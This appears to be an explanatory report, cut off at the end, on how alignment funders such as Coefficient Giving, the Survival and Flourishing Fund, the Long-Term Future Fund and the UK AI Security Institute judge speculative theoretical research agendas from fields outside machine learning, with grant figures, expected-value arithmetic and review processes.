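# How alignment funders evaluate speculative theoretical agendas from outside machine learning

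## The agendas, the funders and why the work is hard to judge

AI alignment is the study of how to build and deploy AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* points out that current methods may later stop working, so researchers look ahead to more capable systems.

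Most alignment research is a branch of machine learning, in which a team trains or probes a model and publishes measurements of its behaviour. An outside agenda is a theoretical research programme for alignment whose main ideas come from another field. Agent foundations, for many years the speciality of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, uses logic, probability and decision theory to study idealised agents, such as one that must reason about a world that includes itself. Computational mechanics comes from physics and identifies the smallest set of internal states that an ideal predictor of a process needs; alignment researchers look for traces of those states inside language models. Singular learning theory uses algebraic geometry and statistics to study how the shape of the set of best-fitting parameters affects what a model learns. Theoretical biology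 supplies looser analogies. For example, the way single cells came to act together as one organism might hint at how many AI systems could become one agent.

These agendas overlap with machine learning to different degrees. Researchers in computational mechanics and singular learning theory now run experiments on neural networks, whereas much of agent foundations is still deconfusion research, which is work to make a vague concept precise enough to reason about before anyone proposes a method.

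Few of these agendas began with an experiment that would soon show whether they work. The usual argument for funding them anyway is that they are a hedge. When OpenAI gave money to an independent alignment fund in February 2026, it argued in a statement for research that "would matter even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" (Business Today, *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*).

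### The funders in late 2026

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for applicants and donors, counts 226 public grants for 2025. That suggests an average grant of around $1.5 million, though the two figures do not cover quite the same grants. Staff usually find grantees through their own research instead of waiting for applications. In 2026 the organisation made its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to Resolution, a new body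 under Geoffrey Irving for rigorous alignment research. It gave another $10 million to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) mostly directs the money of Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. It uses the S-process, in which several recommenders state how much each further dollar to each applicant is worth. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) gives a total of $34.33 million, and the bulletin counts 89 grants, so the average was a little under $390,000. Outside agendas did fairly well from that round:

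| Recipient | Field | Recommended in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | Agent foundations | $593,000 |
| Timaeus | Singular learning theory | $276,000 |
| John Wentworth | Agent foundations | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two grants) | Agent foundations | $244,000 |
| Topos Institute | Category theory | $220,000 |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory | Learning theory of agents | $140,000 |
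| Live Theory | Conceptual research | $128,000 |

These sums total about $1.86 million, or about 5% of the round, and part of the money depended on other donors matching it. MIRI received another $1.6 million, but by then it had shifted mainly to public communication and policy. For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned $10–20 million for its main track, along with smaller tracks.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which began in 2017, long made small grants to individuals and paid for a good deal of early work on unusual agendas. It is now closing. In August 2026 Caleb Parikh, who led it, announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that its managers were stepping back and would spend down the remaining money, about $3.7 million. The fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, or about $42,000 each, according to Lowe Lundin's *EA Funds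 is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Lundin runs the Transformative AI Fund, the LTFF's successor, which started with roughly $1 million and expects to make grants mostly below $150,000. Much of the LTFF's remaining money was to be distributed through *Lightcone Commons*, a platform that the former LTFF manager Oliver Habryka launched in 2026. The platform also uses the S-process, and Habryka planned about $20 million of grants for its first round.

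Grants on Manifund, a website where anyone can post a project for donors to see, are even smaller. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Manifund's 2025 total at $6 million across 234 grants, or about $26,000 each. Some of that money passes through regrantors, who use their own judgement to make grants from a budget a donor gives them.

Two public bodies in Britain fund theory. One, the AI Security Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, foundations and other governments. The first round drew more than 800 applications, and 60 projects in fields including mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science received a total of £27 million. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The institute had promised a second round for summer 2026, but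 later told applicants on its *The Alignment Project* page that a similar programme was unlikely that year.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has £59 million for its Safeguarded AI programme, which aims to use AI agents to model and verify critical systems. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams in category theory, probability and formal logic, as well as a learning-theoretic project under the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, whose group appears in the table above as the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. That project and several other theory projects have since closed.

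Funders also meet researchers through training programmes. The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship brings researchers from other disciplines into alignment; the organisation behind it now calls itself Principles of Intelligence. MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) pairs newcomers with established mentors. AI Safety Camp forms part-time teams to work on projects that a research lead proposes. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,014,000 for PIBBSS (nearly all of it as a matching pledge), $289,000 for MATS and $200,000 for AI Safety Camp.

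### Four difficulties

A venture capitalist learns within some years whether a company makes money. In AI safety the ground truth is whether advanced AI turns out well, and that answer comes too late to help anyone choose grants, as the forum writer plex observes in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* (2025). Experimenters have partial substitutes, such as testing whether a method catches a model's misbehaviour. These tests give them a feedback loop, which is a repeated check against proof, data or a working system that shows whether an idea is going wrong. Theorists with agendas from outside machine learning often have only proof to check their ideas against.

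A reviewer has to judge relevance and progress separately. Relevance is whether solving the stated problem would help with alignment, and progress is whether the researcher is solving it. A correct theorem about idealised agents is good evidence of progress but almost no evidence of relevance. To judge relevance, the reviewer has to rely on the theory of change, the stated chain of steps from the research to a reduction in risk, and the last steps of that chain usually concern systems that nobody has built.

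Answering both questions takes someone who knows both alignment and the relevant physics or mathematics, and few people do. Parikh writes that grantmakers rarely understand any area deeply without many years of prior experience, which makes it hard for them to build conviction in promising ideas of low status. The LTFF's answer was to rely on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their week on research or running organisations. Linchuan Zhang, another of its managers, argued in Linch, calebp and colleagues' *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* that whoever leads a technical fund should be good at the field, though not necessarily among its best scientists. For an outside agenda, that person would need to be good at two fields.

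Staff numbers have grown since then. In that 2023 discussion, an Open Philanthropy employee said the organisation had one person working full-time on technical AI safety grants. The bulletin now lists 70 staff across all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work. But a post from inside the organisation, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes hiring rounds that routinely end with fewer recruits than planned.

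Funders are short of time as well as expertise. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer and four-time SFF recommender, reports in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that recommenders in the 2026 round had a nominal 30 hours to review more than 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. Mowshowitz spends longer, sometimes several times longer, and can draw on knowledge from earlier rounds, but even half an hour is not enough to read a mathematical research agenda from a stranger.

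Recommenders differ in how much they support the same organization. In 2025, the three recommenders on SFF's "Freedom" track accounted for $1,002,000 of the sum for PIBBSS, and the six on its main track accounted for $12,000. Part of that gap may come from the procedure, since money from one track reduces the need for money from another.

In many sciences, a grantmaker who lacks the expertise to judge a piece of work can rely on the judgement of journals. Alignment agendas from outside machine learning tend not to suit any established venue. Machine-learning conferences favour experiments, and mathematics journals favour theorems that interest mathematicians. A piece of deconfusion research may end in a new definition and an account of why the old ones failed, and its author is likely to post it on a forum such as LessWrong. Even ARIA, which funds many university groups, asked its theory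 teams to jointly produce a dissertation-length definition of a set of formal languages, which may be what the programme needed but is awkward to submit to a journal.

Applicants often have little public record. Many of the LTFF's grants, for example, went to individuals or brand-new projects. Established scholars who are new to alignment have a record, but it may not cover what funders need to know. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute sought out researchers "who may have never considered this topic before". A professor of economics may have thirty years of publications that show an ability to make progress on hard problems, but none that shows judgement about which problems matter for alignment. Affiliation can also understate a researcher's record. ARIA lists David Corfield as an independent researcher, although Corfield has written books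 on the philosophy of mathematics.

### The complaint about legible signals

A merit is legible if someone without the researcher's expertice can judge it, for example through publications, credentials or test results. Funders who are short of expert time have reason to rely on legible merits, but plex's main criticism is that the largest funders rely on little else. In a review, plex calls Open Philanthropy "over-reliant on legible signals of worthiness" and objects to the weight it gives to model evaluations, to interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and to academics whose work, in plex's opinion, cannot scale to superintelligence. As a remedy, plex proposes hiring some of the few people who can assess conceptual research on its technical merit.

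Other funders draw similar criticism from plex, who thinks Manifund gives too much weight to public profile when it picks regrantors. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, seems to fund only academics with good credentials. The Alignment Project has no focus area for deconfusion and agent foundations. Of these funders, plex rates SFF highest, though its process suits organisations better than individuals.

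This is the verdict of one person, plex, based on long acquaintance with the field and a brief look through about five years of Open Philanthropy's grants, without a count of the unusual proposals the funder saw or refused. The author takes no salary from the grants in question but has helped projects that received money from some of these funders, and has friends among their grantees. But Mowshowitz similarly expects new donors, left to themselves, to put much of their money into "legible, safe choices" and to miss the weird and the small ones.

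Several funders answered in the same thread. Manifund's representative conceded that regrantors were less active than he would like, but challenged plex to judge them by their grants rather than their "vibe". He guessed that Manifund's bar for significant funding was much like everyone else's. In reply, plex said that about two-thirds of the projects on the open projects page had no funding, and that applicants had no assurance that anyone with a budget would read their proposals. A respondent with inside knowledge of SFF's software counted about four individuals among the recipients of the latest round. The respondent also pointed to speculation grants, which let trusted people approve money before the full round ends. This did not satisfy plex, because applicants for these grants must still complete the long form and go through the whole evaluation.

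A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, agreed there was no great public evidence of its usefulness and offered more information to people seriously considering gifts above $100,000. plex reported a productive call, apparently with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and promised to write up the points of disagreement after speaking to another.

The written replies therefore deal mostly with access and transparency, and they leave the charge about legibility largely unanswered. The grants only partly fit that charge. ARIA, a government agency, funded Kosoy's highly abstract programme. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute twelve days after the first conversation, which suggests a willingness to take risks, but a Fields Medal is also one of the most legible credentials.

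## Deciding whether a long shot is worth the money

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, explained the reasoning behind hits-based giving, in which a donor knowingly funds many projects that will probably fail. A few large successes could justify the cost of the whole portfolio. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million. One is certain to prevent 500 premature deaths, and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Both have an expected value of 500 deaths prevented (each outcome multiplied by its probability, then added up), so a donor who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer either.

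Karnofsky leaned towards risk partly because of past successes in philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for farming research that led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick paid for early work on the contraceptive pill. He also argued that philanthropists are unusually free to support ideas that are new or hard to explain, because they answer to neither voters nor shareholders. In a footnote, he admitted that survivorship bias might make the historical record look better than it was, since it was unclear how many failed projects there had been for each success.

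### What a funder gives up and what it needs instead

Karnofsky dropped several requirements that sound like common sense, reasoning that rules that would have blocked the biggest past successes are bad rules for finding the next one. He did not require strong evidence, because collecting it usually takes long and well-funded effort, so an idea that already has it is seldom neglected. He did not require expert agreement either, because some of the best grants pay for work that later changes experts' minds. He would still worry if nobody with long experience of an issue agreed with the funder, and where experts disagree, the funder has to learn enough to take a side. He also did not expect staff to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared they would avoid good grants that were awkward to explain.

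Karnofsky wanted funders to rely on deep understanding instead of evidence and consensus. He thought a funder should know the issues, literature and people around a cause, or have a high-trust relationship with someone who does. It should weigh the best and worst plausible outcomes, leave the decision to very few people and give strong leaders money with few conditions. In his ideal grant, a knowledgeable staff member is excited about a person with an unusual approach and, when questioned, shows that they have thought hard about how it might fail.

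For an outside agenda this is a demanding substitute, since so few people know both alignment and the relevant field.

Karnofsky also described some warning signs. If a project looks like a natural fit for another funder, that funder may be about to pay for it or may have declined for good reason. An idea that matches conventional wisdom or benefits a wealthy interest group should already have attracted money. Superficial knowledge is especially dangerous, because a donor who funds whatever sounds exciting and lacks support tends to end up with projects that better-informed donors turned down. Karnofsky also warned against arrogance in funders, by which he meant being certain about a favourite cause, drawing conclusions from little information, and being willing to deceive or coerce people for the sake of the mission.

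Coefficient Giving still does not require conventional validation, but it now tries to fund only grantees with "clear goals and legible outputs", according to *Hits-Based Giving*, which updates its 2016 essay. If staff are unsure what success would look like, they do not fund the project. They also favour people with strong track records because they have found that past performance predicts later results. A theorist with a precise open problem could meet these conditions, but it is harder for deconfusion researchers, who start without one.

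### Seed grants and the funding bar

The Long-Term Future Fund applied the idea to much smaller sums. From March 2022 to March 2023 it received 878 applications and funded 263, with an average grant of $34,600. Its managers saw these as seed grants that larger funders could follow up if a project did well. A principal investigator scored each application from −5 to +5, other managers could add their scores, and the fund funded the project if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and by August 2023 it was 2.9, because applications had improved while donations had fallen.

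Managers rarely did a full expected value calculation. One guessed that colleagues did a rough one for 5–20% of grants, and another preferred to compare each application with an imagined grant that was only just worth funding. Managers scored applications to decide whether they cleared the bar, and did not try to score precisely those far above or below it.

Averaging scores fits poorly with hits-based giving because it favours proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose three managers score a strange proposal 5, 1 and 1. Its average is 2.3, so it fails at a threshold of 2.9, while a proposal that everyone scores 3 passes. A scale that stops at 5 also can't show that one project might be fifty times as valuable as another. Managers could make up for these problems by discussing the proposals with each other.

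To show donors where its funding bar was, the fund published fictional grants based on real applications. With only $100,000 to spend over six months, it might have given $55,000 to a highly recommended graduate in theoretical computer science to look for new ways that advanced models fail. With $1 million, it might also have given a physics doctoral student $7,500 to help them move into AI safety. An $85,000 grant for a computer scientist to switch to agent foundations appeared only at $7.5 million. That budget matched the old threshold of 2.0, which had risen by August 2023, so the application would have been rejected then. But the applicant had already received money to learn machine learning safety "without substantial results", which would count against an applicant in any field, so the example is weak evidence of a bias against agent foundations.

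The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, a later list of borderline cases, has nine fictionalised projects costing between $6,000 and $175,000. Four are technical work on AI, all by applicants with published research. None is an outside agenda of the kind described above. Nine blended examples cannot establish a rate, but they suggest that by then an applicant with a respectable publication record could still only just reach the bar.

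The funds that carry on the LTFF's work make the same bet. Some LTFF managers continue at the AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, whose *Our grantmaking process* compares the fund's approach to that of a venture capital firm backing many start-ups. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, Lundin expects most grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest.

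### The arithmetic of a long shot

Suppose a safe project has a 60% chance of producing 1 unit of value, so its expected value is 0.6 units. A long shot that costs the same and has a 2% chance of producing 50 units has an expected value of 1 unit, which makes it the better grant. If the long shot's true chance is only 0.5%, its expected value falls to 0.25 units, less than half that of the safe project.

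The two are equal when the long shot's chance is 1.2%. A grantmaker therefore has to know whether the true chance is above or below 1.2%, and hardly anyone can tell a 2% chance from a 0.5% chance by thinking about it. Small mistakes also multiply. A reviewer might reach 2% by giving a theorist a 20% chance of solving the stated problem, the solution a 20% chance of being relevant to real systems, and developers a 50% chance of using it. If the right figures are 12%, 12% and 35%, the product is only 0.5%, even though each guess was less than double the right figure.

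Choosing among many proposals makes overestimation worse. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that when a decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value will on average be lower than that estimate, even when every estimate is unbiased, because a project is more likely to rank first if its value has been overestimated. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of MIRI who later worked at Open Philanthropy, gave figures for the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). If all the options are equally good, the highest estimate among three will be too high by about 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the highest among thirty by about 2.

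A fund that makes many grants has the same problem in a milder form. If all 878 of the LTFF's applications had been equally good and their scores had differed only by chance, the top 263 would have scored, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations above their real worth.

The usual correction pulls each estimate back towards what the funder would have expected of a typical project before looking at this one:

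revised value = prior mean + [prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)] × (estimate − prior mean)

The prior mean is the value of a typical project, the prior variance measures how much projects really differ, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. The fraction in brackets is the weight given to the estimate. If a typical project is worth 1 and a reviewer estimates an outside agenda at 10, a weight of 0.1 gives a revised value of 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9. That weight means the reviewer's typical error is three times the real spread among projects. A well-understood project with an estimate of only 3 can rank higher after revision.

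| Project | Estimate | Weight on the estimate | Revised value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside agenda | 10 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| Well-understood project | 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Outside agenda, if such agendas really differ twice as much | 10 | 0.31 | 3.8 |

Karnofsky had argued for this kind of adjustment five years before the essay on hits, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He was criticizing donors who multiply rough guesses together and give to whatever comes out highest. In one of his examples, the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claimed value is X with a standard deviation of X. The adjusted estimate is then X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 100 about 0.01, so a more extravagant claim counts for less if the evidence is no better. Funders can use this argument to answer applicants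 who say that any chance of saving the world justifies a grant.

The 2011 argument favours well-grounded estimates, while the 2016 essay advises funders not to insist on strong evidence. The two are compatible if deep understanding can substitute for strong evidence. Suppose an expert reviewer reduces the typical error from three times the real spread to the same size as the spread. The weight on the reviewer's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and an agenda that the reviewer still puts at 10 is now worth 5.5. However, many agendas that first looked like a 10 will get a lower estimate once the expert has read them.

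In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the blogger titotal built a toy model of a donor choosing among fifteen well-grounded and fifteen speculative projects. The true values of all thirty came from the same distribution, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative projects. A donor who took the highest estimate chose a speculative project 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. Ignoring the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as taking the highest estimate. Correcting the estimates for their expected error worked better than either policy, and led the donor to choose a grounded project about 90% of the time.

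titotal is careful to say that this result depends on giving both groups the same true spread. Hits-based giving assumes that they differ, with speculative work containing more of the enormous successes. The bottom row of the table shows how much this matters: doubling the real spread among outside agendas moves the agenda from second place to first. Nobody has measured that spread. If true values have a long tail of rare, huge successes, the simple formula can also discount a high estimate too heavily, but if the errors have the long tail, it discounts too little. Errors that several projects share complicate things again.

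Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that the Bayesian remedy is often unrealistic where funders understand their uncertainty poorly. That seems right if the goal is a precise adjustment, but a funder who cannot fill in the formula still knows which way to adjust. titotal points out that giving up on numbers does not help, because gut feelings contain errors too. Coefficient Giving suspects that its models and intuitions are more often optimistic than pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour lower-risk grants.

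### Other funders, the rest of the portfolio and time

A grant achieves less if somebody else would have funded the work. If another donor has a 70% chance of funding the long shot worth 1.0, the first donor's money adds about 0.3, plus whatever good the second donor then does with the money saved. This has traditionally favoured outside agendas. But a lack of other funders can mean that nobody has looked, or that several people looked and said no, and a funder should respond to these in opposite ways. The easiest way to find out which happened is to ask the other funders.

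The case for funding long shots may also be changing as more money becomes available. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, few other funders made AI safety grants in 2017, whereas several now run large programmes, and employees of AI companies may have billions of dollars to give. Lundin cites an estimate that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending. Early grants still matter on this view because large donors need organisations to give to, and a first cheque of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. It is much less certain that the new money will reach unusual theory, and agendas from outside machine learning could remain neglected even in a very rich field.

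Diversity can justify a grant that looks poor on its own. Suppose a funder has five projects, each with a 10% chance of solving a problem that needs solving only once. If they succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 41%. If they all rely on the same assumption about how AI will develop, and either all succeed or all fail, the chance is 10%. In that extreme case, a sixth project of the same kind adds nothing, while an unrelated agenda with only a 2% chance of success adds 1.8 percentage points.

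Real portfolios lie between these cases. In a 2016 account of its budgets, Open Philanthropy described giving substantial sums to each worldview it found highly plausible, and accepting lower cost-effectiveness where a grant added to its knowledge. Both policies leave room for outside agendas. However, a worthless agenda is also uncorrelated with the rest of the portfolio, so diversity can only raise the value of work that already has some chance of success.

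The most serious argument against long theoretical programmes is currently that they may not finish in time. Suppose the agenda worth 1.0 needs ten years, and there is a 25% chance that the decisive period in AI development is at least ten years away. The agenda's value falls to 0.25, the same as if its chance of success had been 0.5% from the start.

Forecasts of that period changed a lot during 2026. Isshiki, in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る* (2026), reported that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had forecast automated coding for around May 2031 and superintelligence for around July 2034. By November the group thought it more likely than not that AI would become able to fully automate AI research in 2027. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance of this happening in 2027 at a little under 50% and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end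 of 2028.

Part of the reason was an investigation inside Anthropic by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Naam disagrees with the shortest forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which uses OpenAI's and Google's records of real work. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's systems could reliably complete grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Five months of data is not much, and even if capabilities rise more slowly than the steepest forecasts, a ten-year research programme could still finish too late.

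Funders have not settled on a response. Coefficient Giving still lists the freedom to back work that "may take decades to show results" as one of philanthropy's advantages, and its grant to Resolution shows that it still supports rigorous research. Lundin wants to move quickly, citing an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will strongly affect whether the field grows large enough in time. That argument is about starting organisations, and it favours early grants but gives no basis for choosing which kind of research to fund.

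Several things reduce the discount. A theory may be useful before it is complete, for example if a new definition changes what experimenters measure. AI systems that speed up research could also shorten the ten years, though they would probably help more with progress than with relevance, because a machine can check a proof more easily than it can check whether the theorem matters. Laboratories or governments might also slow AI development. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible, and says that a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and should have a fallback in case events take longer. A single agenda is unlikely to meet both conditions, but a portfolio can. Long theoretical work then belongs in the part of the portfolio meant for scenarios in which AI develops more slowly, and its budget should depend on how likely those scenarios are.

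### Whether "hits-based" can excuse any grant

If a funder expects most of its grants to fail, a failed grant doesn't seem to prove that it chose badly, and a critic can fairly ask what would. Karnofsky saw this difficulty and warned that hits-based giving would make the organisation look overconfident and underinformed, with a real risk that it would be both. His safeguards were to admit uncertainty, study the objections and behave honestly. Outsiders can partly observe these good habits, but a funder that has them may still choose badly for twenty years.

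The LTFF's refusals are a better defence of tolerating failure. The fund said it tolerated failure, but it still turned down about 70% of applications in the year to March 2023, so in practice it did not use that tolerance to justify funding everything. A long shot has to compete with other long shots as well as with safe projects. Still, a record of refusals shows only that a funder is selective, and it might favour the wrong projects.

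A funder can test whether its long shots are worth the money by counting how many succeed. In December 2016, Peter Wildeford proposed a study to do this in *How many hits does hits-based giving get* and offered $1,500 to have it done. Such a count is informative only if the funder says in advance what a hit is and how often it expects one. In the earlier example, a hit is worth 50 units and the safe alternative is worth 0.6, so the portfolio needs at least one hit in every 83 grants to beat the safe alternative.

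An observer can learn very little from a high failure rate. Out of 100 grants, about 98 will fail if each has a 2% chance of success, and about 99.5 will fail if each has a 0.5% chance. A long run without any success is more informative. If each grant has a 10% chance, 29 failures in a row would happen by luck less than 5% of the time. If each has a 2% chance, it would take 149 failures in a row to reach that threshold. A run of 149 failures would have a 47% chance of occurring if the true rate were 0.5%, so it would favour the 0.5% estimate over the 2% estimate by more than nine to one.

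The Survival and Flourishing Fund supported seven outside agendas in 2025, and at seven new agendas a year it would need more than two decades to reach 149. The calculation also assumes that the grants are independent. If twenty agendas all rely on the same mistaken picture of what advanced AI will be like, their failures count as closer to one failure than twenty.

Funders can't use successes in other fields to estimate how likely a speculative alignment agenda is to succeed. The hits Coefficient Giving names are David Baker's work on protein design, the movement to relax zoning rules, and campaigns to get hens out of cages. It also names disappointments, including gene drives against malaria, which have advanced scientifically but not yet saved lives. It gives no totals, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these examples. Baker's success is also a poor guide to theoretical work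 by outsiders, because he was already a leader in his field and his laboratory could test whether a designed protein worked.

A funder can check its forecasts sooner if they are about nearer events. Coefficient Giving's investigators estimate their grants' odds of success and track the results. If a funder gives 100 independent projects a 10% chance each of reaching a specified result within two years, about ten should succeed, and if the estimates are right, the chance of four or fewer successes is only about 2%. For an outside agenda, the result might be a proof of a stated conjecture or an experiment by another group that uses the theory. Releasing the money in stages would limit the loss if the funder is wrong. But these results mostly measure progress, so a portfolio could meet every such forecast and still not be relevant to alignment.

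## Setting the problem first and inviting other disciplines to answer

Some funders publish problems they already think are worth solving and invite specialists from other fields to work on them. The funder judges relevance once, when it writes the call, so its reviewers can concentrate on feasibility and skill. In an open fund, by contrast, a theorist often applies with a whole framework, and the funder has to decide both whether its central problem matters and whether the theorist can solve it.

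Setting the problem first makes proposals easier to compare. If two teams want to work on the same problem, a solution would be about equally relevant whichever team found it, so a reviewer can rank them by their chance of finding one. Misjudging the problem's relevance then doesn't affect which team gets funded, but if the problem turns out not to matter, every grant made for it is wasted, however good the teams were.

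### The Alignment Project's list of problems

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built its Alignment Project around two questions, set out in *Our priority research areas*: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. The institute lists eleven research areas under these questions, ordered roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. The first five are information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economics and game theory, probabilistic methods, and learning theory. The rest are guarantees in reinforcement learning, cognitive science, interpretability, benchmark design, methods for adjusting models after their main training, and AI control, which means limiting the harm that a misaligned system could do. The institute tells readers to skip to their own discipline.

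According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately picked areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. Seven outside advisers, including the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the psychologist Marcelo Mattar, guide the project's focus. Staff also sought out applicants. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), Geoffrey Irving, then at the institute, told users of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and software verification working on safety, including people new to it.

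Most entries on the list have a summary of the problem, a paragraph on why it matters, some subproblems and a reading list. The debate entry in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, for example, concerns a method in which AI systems argue before a weaker judge, in the hope that true claims are easier to defend than false ones. In a recent version, one system (the prover) breaks a hard claim into smaller ones, and another (the estimator) gives each a probability. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time. The institute suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable, and asks for a proof or a counterexample.

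A complexity theorist could work on that problem for a year without having any opinion about the risks of AI. The institute has already explained why it is relevant: people will need to reward good behaviour in systems whose work they cannot check themselves. UK AISI asks other disciplines looser questions. For example, it asks economists whether other ways of modelling bounded rationality (decision-making with limited information or computing power) would lead to different predictions about how powerful AI systems behave.

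The entries vary a lot in how much they give an applicant to work with:

| Entry | Subproblems listed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debate protocols | 10 | Prove that the estimator needs exponential time, or find a counterexample |
| Heuristic arguments | 2 | Prove a conjecture that outrageous mathematical coincidences always have a reason |
| Inner alignment and agent foundations | 6 | Find a formal language for limited agents that learn about the world while acting in it |
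| Moonshots that define new paradigms | 0 | None |

UK AISI warns readers not to take the level of detail as a ranking. In its launch post, it explains that much of the difference comes from what its own teams and collaborators have worked on, which is why many of the alignment questions concern debate and similar methods. The explanation is fair, but the difference still affects applicants. A newcomer to debate gets ten well-defined problems, whereas someone with a moonshot has to make the whole case for relevance alone, much as in an open application.

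Writing a good problem takes knowledge of both alignment and the other field. People who have both are still scarce, but the funder needs them once per problem instead of once per application.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks, from 30 July to 10 September 2025, to send a short expression of interest. The timetable in UK AISI's *How to apply* then allowed one week for a first decision. The institute checked eligibility, then passed the applications to its research sponsors, experts assigned to projects by subject. It shortlisted 101 of the roughly 800 applicants.

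Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks working with a research sponsor, who helped it improve its theory of change, plan and budget. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors took no part in either step, because the institute wanted to avoid what UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) calls "advocacy bias". Other funders in the coalition could also score proposals by their own criteria.

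In the end, 60 of the 101 shortlisted teams received grants. About seven in eight applicants had been rejected at the first stage, which accounts for roughly 94% of all rejections, and the institute gave them no individual feedback. The careful review therefore began after most of the decisions had been made. A short form and a quick decision may be enough for a familiar kind of project, but an unusual one needs more explanation, and applicants had a strict word limit.

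The institute used five criteria:

- Relevance: the proposal has a well-defined problem and fits the project's aims.
- Feasibility: it has clear objectives, a method and expected outcomes, within a realistic time and budget.
- Innovation: it goes beyond incremental improvements to existing work.
- Actionability: it will produce tangible outputs that others can use.
- Capacity: the team has the skills and track record to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

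Relevance is still one of the criteria, so the institute did not entirely settle which proposals were relevant when it wrote the call. It still had to judge relevance because it also welcomed ideas outside its listed problems.

A proposal had to pass all five criteria. The Long-Term Future Fund's averaging let one manager's enthusiasm make up for another's doubts, but under this rule an extraordinary score for innovation cannot rescue a proposal that fails on feasibility. If a proposal had an 80% chance of passing each criterion, and the five were independent, it would pass them all only 33% of the time. Deconfusion research is badly placed here, since its author often cannot state the expected outcome and may have nothing tangible to hand over except a better definition. (How reviewers score novelty in practice is a question for the studies of grant review discussed later.)

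In other respects the rules suited theorists. The institute said it had no preference between theoretical and empirical work, or between early results and long-term ones, and it accepted a research paper as a deliverable. A large request did not count against an applicant who could justify it. Lone researchers could apply, and the institute offered to match some of them with an organisation that would receive the money. But it recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 months where it paid for them directly, which is short for developing a new theory. It also told career changers that they were less likely to succeed without evidence that they had delivered work "in the field", but did not say whether this meant their own field or AI safety. An economist new to alignment could easily meet the first requirement, while the second would count against many of the people the call was trying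 to attract.

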